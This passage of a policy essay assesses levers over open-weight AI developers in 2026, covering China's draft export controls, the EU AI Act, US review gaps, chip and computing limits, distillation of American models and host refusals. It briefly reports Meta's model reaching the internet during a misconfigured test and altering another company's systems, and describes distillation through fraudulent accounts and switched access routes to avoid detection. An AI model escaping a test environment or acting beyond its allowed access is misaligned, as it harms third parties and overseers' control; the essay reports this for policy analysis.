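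The ban that matters most for frontier risk would cover AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it and hides it from detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools for finding software flaws would need a licence but would not be banned, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). This is sensible, since defenders need such tools too. The ministry says it is worried that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire attack technology, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

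Developers would also need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of some large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this would apply to a large model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which the model must also have been trained on sensitive "important data". Both law firms treat the data rule as separate, which is probably right, so a model's size alone would be enough to require a licence.

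The computing test doesn't yet catch anyone. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. By contrast, four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a model is

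C ≈ 6 · N · T

where N is the number of parameters active on each token and T the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but activates only 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training then takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, although the model is large enough to need a licence. A developer could still avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

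The top-ten test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings can measure performance, usage, training efficiency or safety. Under a literal reading of the test, a developer might need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest in the world.

#### The treatment of open releases

The draft makes these controls much weaker for developers that publish weights. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and open releases of restricted technology would qualify for automatic licences. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". A developer could also let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or an API without a licence. The controls would mainly slow private transfers, such as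 installing the model on a foreign company's computers.

But automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, not to banned technology. The final text therefore needs to specify whether a general-purpose model that can write effective malicious code counts as banned. If it does, its developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. Several developers have already reduced their models' hacking abilities, though they may also have had other reasons.

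As ChinaTalk points out, the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish their next model before the rules become final if it will exceed the thresholds. The public consultation ended in mid-November.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any listed technology, including exports already under way. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Registration isn't a licence, and companies decide for themselves whether they need to register. But officials can learn of a release through registration while there is still time to stop it, and customers rarely find out that early.

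Officials might not use that information to reduce frontier risk. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. An official with that aim might refuse a harmless transfer because it would help a foreign competitor, and approve a dangerous open release because it would promote Chinese technology.

The government can enforce such decisions even against companies that have moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence.

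### Whether Beijing wants to restrict open models

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source at an AI conference in Shanghai. His next point was about risk awareness and control, and he ended with a call for better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took the call for openness as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

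He has little doubt that it could stop a release, by legal or other means. Since officials allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that they didn't consider those models an unacceptable risk. They had at least considered intervening. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported nine days before Xi's speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and that the options went as far as barring public release.

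Webster considers four possible reasons for a change of policy and doubts that fear of dissidents will be one. Identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach large numbers of people in China unnoticed, the models are trained with some political limits, and running the most capable ones can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Hacking is a more likely reason, since officials might not want China's adversaries or criminals to have an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could also damage the country's reputation, and Webster compares this to the recriminations over Covid. But he notes that China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hacking. Attackers also need skilled people and computing power to use a model, so a higher benchmark score alone may not alarm officials.

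The third possibility is that someone shows that a model can help make a new pathogen, preferably through a laboratory experiment. Even then, the government might tell developers to remove dangerous material from training data and let them keep publishing weights.

Webster also points out that American developers are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first. Chinese officials may therefore expect enough warning to block a similar open model before its release. But their warning time is only the capability lag minus the time it takes for a danger to become apparent after the American release. With a four-month lag on cyber tasks, if a danger took five months to notice, an open model with the same danger would already have been released.

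Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might follow the US in deciding that models with Mythos-like abilities are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. The October draft, which came after Webster's article, does not settle this, because it would ban some attack technology but make most other open releases easy to approve. That is consistent with Webster's account of a government that wants both.

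### The EU AI Act and open models

Foreign law can apply to a developer whose own government prefers not to act. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer that publishes its weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. Developers that publish models this way must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

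The exemptions exist because open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain. They end if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning its capabilities are advanced enough to affect public safety or society on a large scale. Publishing the weights of such a model doesn't show that anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities or reduced them. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

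The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft, so it would cover the largest Chinese training runs, which fall below the draft's threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model also loses the exemptions if its licence requires some users to obtain separate commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large hosting businesses, so Moonshot probably has to prepare the full documentation even if K3 poses no systemic risk.

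The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order changes, and in serious cases restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq describes one set about safety and security, whose recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Chinese developers were reportedly among the recipients.

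Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

The companies had to reply unless the Commission has told them otherwise, although the title of the documents suggests that replying was optional. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU competition law a company may decline to answer a simple request. Mondaq says the same of simple requests under the AI Act, but only when they concern certain AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. Requests about models come under Article 91, under which the developer "shall supply" the information, and the Act allows fines for failing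 to do so.

For the group of more than 30, the requests were mainly about copyright and training data. A reply could reveal whether a developer used material on dangerous biology, but that is not the purpose of the requests, so an assessor shouldn't treat a complete reply as evidence of good safeguards.

The Act also gives customers a little of the leverage they lack elsewhere. A European company that builds on a model, even a small one that downloaded it for free, can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken its duties. The office can use the complaint as grounds for an investigation. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help staff who know about weak safeguards but don't want to resign over them.

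### What a fine or withdrawal order achieves

If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open model four months after its release, the developer would delete the model's page, European hosts would stop offering the model, and law-abiding companies would replace it in their products. This would reduce accidents because fewer people would be running a faulty model, but it would reduce misuse much less because attackers would already have private copies.

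A fine can't change the released model either, but it can make the developer more careful with the next one. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be several billion dollars. For a developer with little revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, which is less than 1% of the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in July 2026 alone.

The Commission also has to collect any fine it imposes. A company that sells to European customers has income there to protect, but a foreign institute that only uploads files may have nothing in the EU for the Commission to seize. Threatening to exclude such an institute from the market may also have little effect, because it has no European sales to lose. Fines and exclusion therefore work best on developers that want European customers, and those customers can already influence these developers.

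A developer can avoid some of the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 denied rights to people and companies based there. Lawful European users lost access, but a criminal in Europe could still get the files from another country.

The Act could have more effect before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the computing threshold or will meet it, which may be well before training ends. If the Commission asked for safety tests at that point, the developer could still fix a serious problem. But the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for approval, so it could publish the weights while officials were still reading the results.

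### Two gaps in American rules

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for new AI models, but has disclosed little about how it works. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign against banning those models by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks the government went too far by exempting open-weight models from review.

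He gives Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, and the model then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026 and planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to exempt the new version from review because its weights were to be published, since it would be harder to correct after release.

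One objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. That is true, but only a closed model's developer can respond by canceling the user's account. A better reply is that a review can measure what the model can do without its safeguards. If the result is bad enough, the government could ask the developer to keep the weights private.

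Another objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans from downloading a dangerous model. MacCarthy says that US law can reach model hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thinks a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it. This would probably reduce accidents and casual misuse. But a foreign intelligence service could easily get a copy, and MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities.

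The review is voluntary, but MacCarthy argues that a company that refuses has to worry about export controls. The threat is credible because the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June. It means little to a Chinese developer that has already published its weights from Beijing.

The other gap is in state law. Illinois applies its rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same figure for its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Thresholds like these spare small companies the cost of compliance, and revenue is easy to check.

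But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was below the threshold a month before it released Kimi K3 and more than double the threshold a month after. California's law counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company growing this fast could publish a highly capable model and stay below the threshold for months. The law probably wouldn't have covered K3 anyway, because no Chinese model is known to have reached 10²⁶ operations. A government institute that gives its models away might never reach the revenue threshold.

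A revenue threshold also selects the developers that already have the most to lose from unhappy customers, and it exempts companies and institutes that face little commercial pressure. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but somebody would have to test the model before release. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements some judgments will be wrong, and that an open model permitted by a badly set threshold would spread worldwide.

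### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In mid-October, on the day China published its draft export controls, KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

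A notification system could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But the announced arrangements cover information sharing and don't limit what developers in either country may build or publish.

Agreeing on such limits is difficult even if both governments would benefit. A government that permits an open release gets most of the benefits, such as prestige and business for its cloud companies, while much of the harm falls on other countries. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 10 to the country it comes from and does harm worth 8 in each of the two countries. The table shows the result for one country, depending on what both governments do.

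| This country's choice | The other country permits releases | The other country forbids them |
|---|---|---|
| Permit releases | −6 | 2 |
| Forbid releases | −8 | 0 |

A government gains 2 by permitting releases, whatever the other government does. If both permit them for this reason, each country ends up at −6, although both would have been better off at 0. An agreement could get them to 0 if each believed that the other would keep to it.

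A limit on open releases would be easier to verify than a limit on training. A laboratory can train a model in secret, but everyone can see when it publishes the weights. The other government would know of a breach within hours, though it couldn't reverse the release. The two sides would still have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, and a developer might present a model as weaker than it is.

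The example uses the same numbers for both countries, but in practice China would give up much more than the United States by agreeing to forbid dangerous open releases. The leading American developers already keep their best models closed, so the United States would lose little. Chinese developers rely on open release to compete abroad, so China would probably want something in return, perhaps on chips.

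MacCarthy thinks the US could offer market access to any model that meets its safety requirements. He argues that by leaving open models out of its review, the government gives up an incentive for China to cooperate. Market access would matter to Moonshot, which wants a share of what American hosts earn from K3, but less to a developer that expects no income from its weights.

The Chinese government can make its developers comply with an international agreement more easily than most governments can. It has a filing system for AI services and now a register of technology exports, and officials don't have to persuade a hostile legislature or wait years for the courts. The leader of a private laboratory in Beijing would be taking a risk by uploading a model after officials had told the company not to. If the government agreed to a limit, Chinese developers would probably observe it.

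So far, however, Beijing has used international agreements mainly to spread its technology. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The October draft includes a promise of easier technology exports to the organization's members. A ban on the most capable open models would make that promise less valuable, and governments that had joined for access to Chinese AI might well object.

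## Choosing among limits on chips, model access and hosting

A government that can't make a foreign developer obey its laws may still control something the developer needs. The United States can restrict sales of advanced chips, and American companies can block access to their models or refuse to host the developer's. But losing chips will push a developer to improve its safeguards only if better safeguards would restore the supply.

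### How chip limits slow training

The time it takes to train a model is roughly

t = C / (n · s)

where C is the number of computing operations the training needs, n the number of chips and s the useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 7,500 of them, a developer could match the largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in 11 weeks. With 750 it would need about two years.

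The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. They lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

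A Commerce Department rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s, low enough to affect flagship training while still allowing smaller jobs. The rule counts linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed abroad, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

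A Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, describes the rule's early effects. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot prefers to rent computers overseas, and if it loses access to all of them, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. These are forecasts, and GLM-5.5 was also behind schedule for other reasons, so people at Z.ai have a reason to blame Washington for the delay.

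If every leading open model came from Moonshot, and each was equally close to the frontier at release, doubling the time between releases from six to 12 months would add about three months to the average capability lag. In practice, a competitor with better access to chips could release a model in the meantime.

Chip limits may also encourage open release, which, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out, lets a developer use other companies' computers.

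### Smuggling, subsidiaries and Chinese chips

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Other purchases may have exploited gaps in the rules. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried about Chinese firms buying banned chips through overseas subsidiaries.

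Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is operating in. The software is optional for customers, and Nvidia has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory. After the smuggling allegations against one of its partners, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, Nvidia said it would require some data centres outside the US to use a tracking tool.

Washington also licensed nearly 900,000 advanced but not top-of-the-line chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. Some may not have arrived, because Chinese regulators blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect the country's own chipmakers, according to Mahadik in *Jensen Huang controversy*.

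Those chipmakers may eventually weaken American leverage. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long runs. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen at first, but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The longer the restrictions last, the more reason these developers have to build a supply of chips that Washington can't cut off.

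### Whether better conduct would restore the supply

Suppose access to chips is worth V to a developer, and better safeguards would cost it c. Its chance of getting a licence is g if it improves its safeguards and b if it doesn't. It has a reason to improve them if

(g − b)V > c

For example, suppose a licence is worth $500 million to the developer (V) and better safeguards cost $50 million (c). If the safeguards would raise the chance of a licence from 10% to 40%, they are worth $150 million to the developer, and it should pay for them. If the chance is 10% either way, they are worth nothing. Denying the licence then slows the developer but gives it no reason to be more careful, however badly it needs the chips.

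So far, the conditions on American licences have had little to do with safeguards. The government allowed H200 sales if there were enough chips for American buyers and Nvidia handed over 25% of the revenue, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Officials also reviewed the buyers for national security, but The New York Times found an empty building at the address of one approved buyer. An agency that misses this would struggle to check whether a laboratory was keeping a promise about model safety.

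Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List have even less to gain from better conduct, because officials refuse them licences by default. Z.ai has kept publishing weights despite being on the list. It released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations. A licensing official might want to reward such a release, but there is no sign that it helped Z.ai get chips.

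Under the November rule, officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). That leaves more room for a bargain in which they license computing for a developer that lets outsiders test its models before release. Rented computing suits such a bargain better than chip sales do, because a government can withdraw permission to rent but can't easily take back chips that have been sold.

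The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also needs American chips, and it may be a better candidate than any Chinese laboratory because its government wants good relations with Washington.

Many supporters of chip controls have aims other than better safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, proposes tighter controls to "degrade" China's AI developers. A developer that thinks the controls are meant to weaken it will not expect them to be eased if it improves its safeguards.

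### Distillation and access to American models

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is ordinary practice when the developer owns both models or has permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

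Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes to the model's architecture, but that doesn't settle whether the company used any of Claude's answers. Anthropic's figures also call for some caution because it is a competitor. However, there is evidence from outside the American laboratories. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models were learning from American models' answers. That doesn't establish how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

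If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 0.4 trillion tokens, little more than 1% of the 30 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch. That is too little to teach a model most of what it knows, but it is a lot for post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how a model performs particular tasks. This fits Chan's comment to VOA that blocking distillation would mostly slow updates between flagship models, while limits on computing would slow the flagships themselves.

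OpenAI and Anthropic can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. According to Reuters' sources, such measures have already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. But one source said Moonshot had responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. If so, developers can get around the measures by distilling whichever frontier model is least protected. The measures also can't stop a developer from distilling an open-weight model on its own computers.

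Blocking distillation may reduce dangerous abilities less than general ones. If The Decoder is right that Anthropic's filters explain K3's weakness at hacking, the filters were already blocking much of the most dangerous material, and a complete block would mainly weaken Moonshot's models at ordinary coding. As with chips, nobody has offered Chinese laboratories access to models in return for better safeguards.

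### The sanctions threat of July 2026

On 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese companies that used covert, industrial-scale distillation (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). An Entity List designation could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. Financial sanctions might hurt it more, because it was raising money and preparing to list its shares with help from Goldman Sachs.

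The following Monday, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, China's commerce ministry accused the US of "AI hegemonism". It said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and promised to take all necessary measures if the US harmed Chinese interests, according to *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* in The Indian Express.

Washington had reason to take this seriously. A month earlier, Beijing had barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies, after the US expanded a list of companies it links to China's military. The ten included the rare earths producer MP Materials, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore harm American firms that have nothing to do with AI.

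According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026. It then listed seven companies, including Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba but not Moonshot, over suspected chip diversion. Alibaba called its subsidiary's inclusion a mistake.

The threat alone does not seem to have stopped distillation, since Moonshot reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models. Even if it had, Moonshot could have satisfied Bessent by giving up distillation without strengthening K3's safeguards.

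### What hosts can refuse, label or trace

After a developer publishes weights, other companies control most of the convenient ways to get the model. A repository such as Hugging Face can delete it, attach a warning, or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. A cloud company that runs the model can check its customers, filter their requests and close accounts. An app store can remove the developer's app. Tse and colleagues regard checks on users by distribution platforms and downstream companies as the main remaining means of control at this stage.

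Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model, Semafor reports. This is a good answer to worries about data reaching China. It applies to misuse only when a responsible company runs the server, and an attacker with enough hardware can run the model themselves.

Cloud companies have said little about testing the Chinese models they offer. Just Security found that Microsoft was the only major provider to claim publicly that it had tested one, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves customers to assess the risks.

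The essay proposes testing standards, covering risks such as jailbreaks and hijacking, that any model could pass whatever its origin. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt them voluntarily at first. A developer that was shut out could get back in by improving its model, so the standards would reward better conduct. But the essay also proposes testing for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A Chinese developer has to follow political limits at home, so it might fail that test however safe its model was, and would then have less reason to improve the model in other ways.

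The US government could instead ban American companies from hosting particular models. It banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. A ban on Moonshot for similar reasons would reduce K3's use in the US, but Moonshot could not get it lifted by improving K3.

#### What happened after two removals

In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an extremist message board. This made the model harder to find, but copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. Copies of K3 would probably be even easier to find after a similar removal, because far more people have a reason to keep one.

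An app store removal had more effect on a developer's conduct. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open. The app returned to the stores in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The concession was small, but DeepSeek knew what it had to change to get its downloads back. Throughout the suspension, anyone in South Korea could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

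#### Mirrors and missing labels

Mirrors, which are copies of a model on other sites, limit how far any one repository can restrict access to it. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large Chinese repository, so a developer whose models Hugging Face refused could upload them there. Labels and usage restrictions can also disappear when someone adapts a model and uploads the new version, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can hide an identifying signal in the weights to help investigators trace these versions, but a skilled user can remove it.

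Hugging Face may also have less reason to refuse popular models in future. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Because Nvidia has an interest in open models, an assessor should check whether Hugging Face's removal policy changes after the sale.

### Preparing defences during the lag

Repairing software does not require cooperation from an open model's developer. It works against attackers who have a private copy of the model, whichever country the model came from, and against those who use closed models. In the earlier worked example, repairs reduced total harm far more than they reduced the open model's share of that harm.

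Defenders have little time. If a developer lagged by 120 days on hacking, defenders who spent 30 days finding flaws and another 30 writing repairs would have 60 days left to get everyone to install them. If chip limits lengthened the lag to 180 days, the time for installation would double to 120 days. Slowing a developer and preparing defences therefore help more together than separately.

Defenders need early access to capable models to use the lag well. A developer can give them that access by releasing a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Restrictions on American models can take it away. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, an anonymous security researcher worries that losing access to the best American systems would leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models will soon do. This is a reason to give trusted defenders access while a model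 is still closed to the public, though officials would have to decide whom to trust.

The Axios report also cites the security company Aisle, which claims that its agents outperform Anthropic's Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a product to sell, but if the claim is even partly right, defenders can start before they have access to the most capable model.

Installing patches is likely to be the slowest part. A browser maker can update millions of people's software automatically, while a hospital may have to test each patch on equipment it can't switch off. Giving organisations like this money would probably reduce harm more than giving them another list of flaws they have no time to fix.

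Defence is harder in biology, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can improve disease detection and prepare vaccines. Some of this takes years, much longer than the current lag, so it has to begin before any model reaches the danger level. Better defence also doesn't help much if a developer loses control of a model during testing, unless the model tries to escape through a flaw that someone has already fixed.

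### Where each lever works

In this table, "works" means a lever has some demonstrated effect on conduct or availability, or protects people directly. "Fails" means it cannot reach the developer or the relevant copies of the model. "Untested" means it could plausibly work but has no clear case yet.

| Lever | Developers that publish weights | State-backed developers | Firms with captive users or controlling owners |
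|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services | Work on content in China, fail on downloaded weights | Work on content if they offer a public service there | Work on content at Tencent, fail on services outside China |
| China's draft export controls | Untested, and near-automatic approval weakens them | Untested | Fail on access through an app or API |
| EU AI Act | Untested before release, fails on private copies | Probably fails without European sales | Untested on frontier risk, but fines could be large |
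| US federal review | Fails, because it leaves out open weights | Fails on foreign institutes that don't take part | Untested, and voluntary |
| US state laws | Fail on developers below the thresholds | Fail on institutes with little revenue | Untested on large American firms |
| Limits agreed by the US and China | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Chips and rented computing | Appear to slow Chinese developers, untested as a reward for safeguards | Untested, but promising in Abu Dhabi | Limit Tencent, fail on American firms |
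| Blocking distillation | Appears to slow Moonshot and Z.ai, untested as a reward for safeguards | Untested | Does little to firms with their own frontier models |
| Financial sanctions and the Entity List | Listing did not stop Z.ai's releases, financial sanctions untested | Untested, with a risk of retaliation | Untested on Tencent, fail on American firms |
| Refusal by repositories and cloud hosts | Works on easy access, fails on mirrors and private copies | Works and fails in the same places | Fails on firms that run their own servers |
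| Refusal by app stores | Worked on DeepSeek's privacy policy, fails on weights | Untested | Untested, since Apple and Google kept Grok |
| Defence during the lag | Works on software flaws if people install repairs | Works in the same way | Works in the same way |

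## Judging whether a developer has changed its conduct

A method of influencing AI developers remains untested until someone can tell whether it changed what a developer did. Autumn 2026 is a useful case because four leading Chinese developers changed a release or published new rules for future releases, and most reports linked these changes to safety.

An assessor has to judge separately what the developer has promised, whether its release has changed, and whether the risk has fallen. A release has changed if the developer publishes a different model than it otherwise would have, or gives users access in a different way. The risk has fallen only if less harm is likely to follow. A developer can keep a weak promise without making anyone safer, and risk can fall without any promise, for example because hospitals have patched their software.

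### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, so nobody can download or customise the full version. This is a real change, because it prevents people from running private copies of that version beyond the reach of customers and regulators. How much it lowers risk depends on what attackers use instead. They can still use the earlier Qwen models whose weights Alibaba published, and Moonshot published a strong alternative in the same season.

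Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before publishing it in early November. It also had two safety companies, the Israeli-American startup Alice and Beijing's Fangcun AI, assess the model's risks before it released the weights, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. The timing counts in Tencent's favour, since a test can affect an open model only before upload. But neither report gives Hy4's scores with and without the removed functions, so it is hard to say how much Tencent gave up.

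Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 5 November. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that removing dangerous material from the training data reduced the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. It still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot attributes the higher score to better coding data in general, which it says made the model better at security work too.

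If the 9.5 points refer to the same benchmark, an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored about 90.5, which is 57.5 points above its predecessor. Filtering would then have removed about a sixth of that increase. So Moonshot's filtering did make the model less capable of hacking than it would otherwise have been, but attackers still gained a model much better at hacking than the one they already had.

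Anthropic's Mythos 5 beat K3.1 Pro by only 3 points on one important cybersecurity benchmark. That doesn't show that they are equally dangerous, since Kimi K3 was also weaker at building attacks than its general test scores suggested. A better check would be to give K3.1 Pro the tests that the British and American institutes gave K3 in July. The other evidence isn't reassuring, though, because the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity scores of any open-weight model and found that it never refused a question on safety grounds, whereas Qwen sometimes did.

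Moonshot argues that publishing the model gives defenders everywhere a tool that a few companies would otherwise keep to themselves. This may be a good reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun, told Ding and Anderson that filtering training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". His company had worked for Tencent on Hy4, so he has some interest in the method's reputation.

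### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek promised more than the other three, although as recently as June it had no published safety framework. Few Chinese developers published safety results. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for about 31 of them (3.6%).

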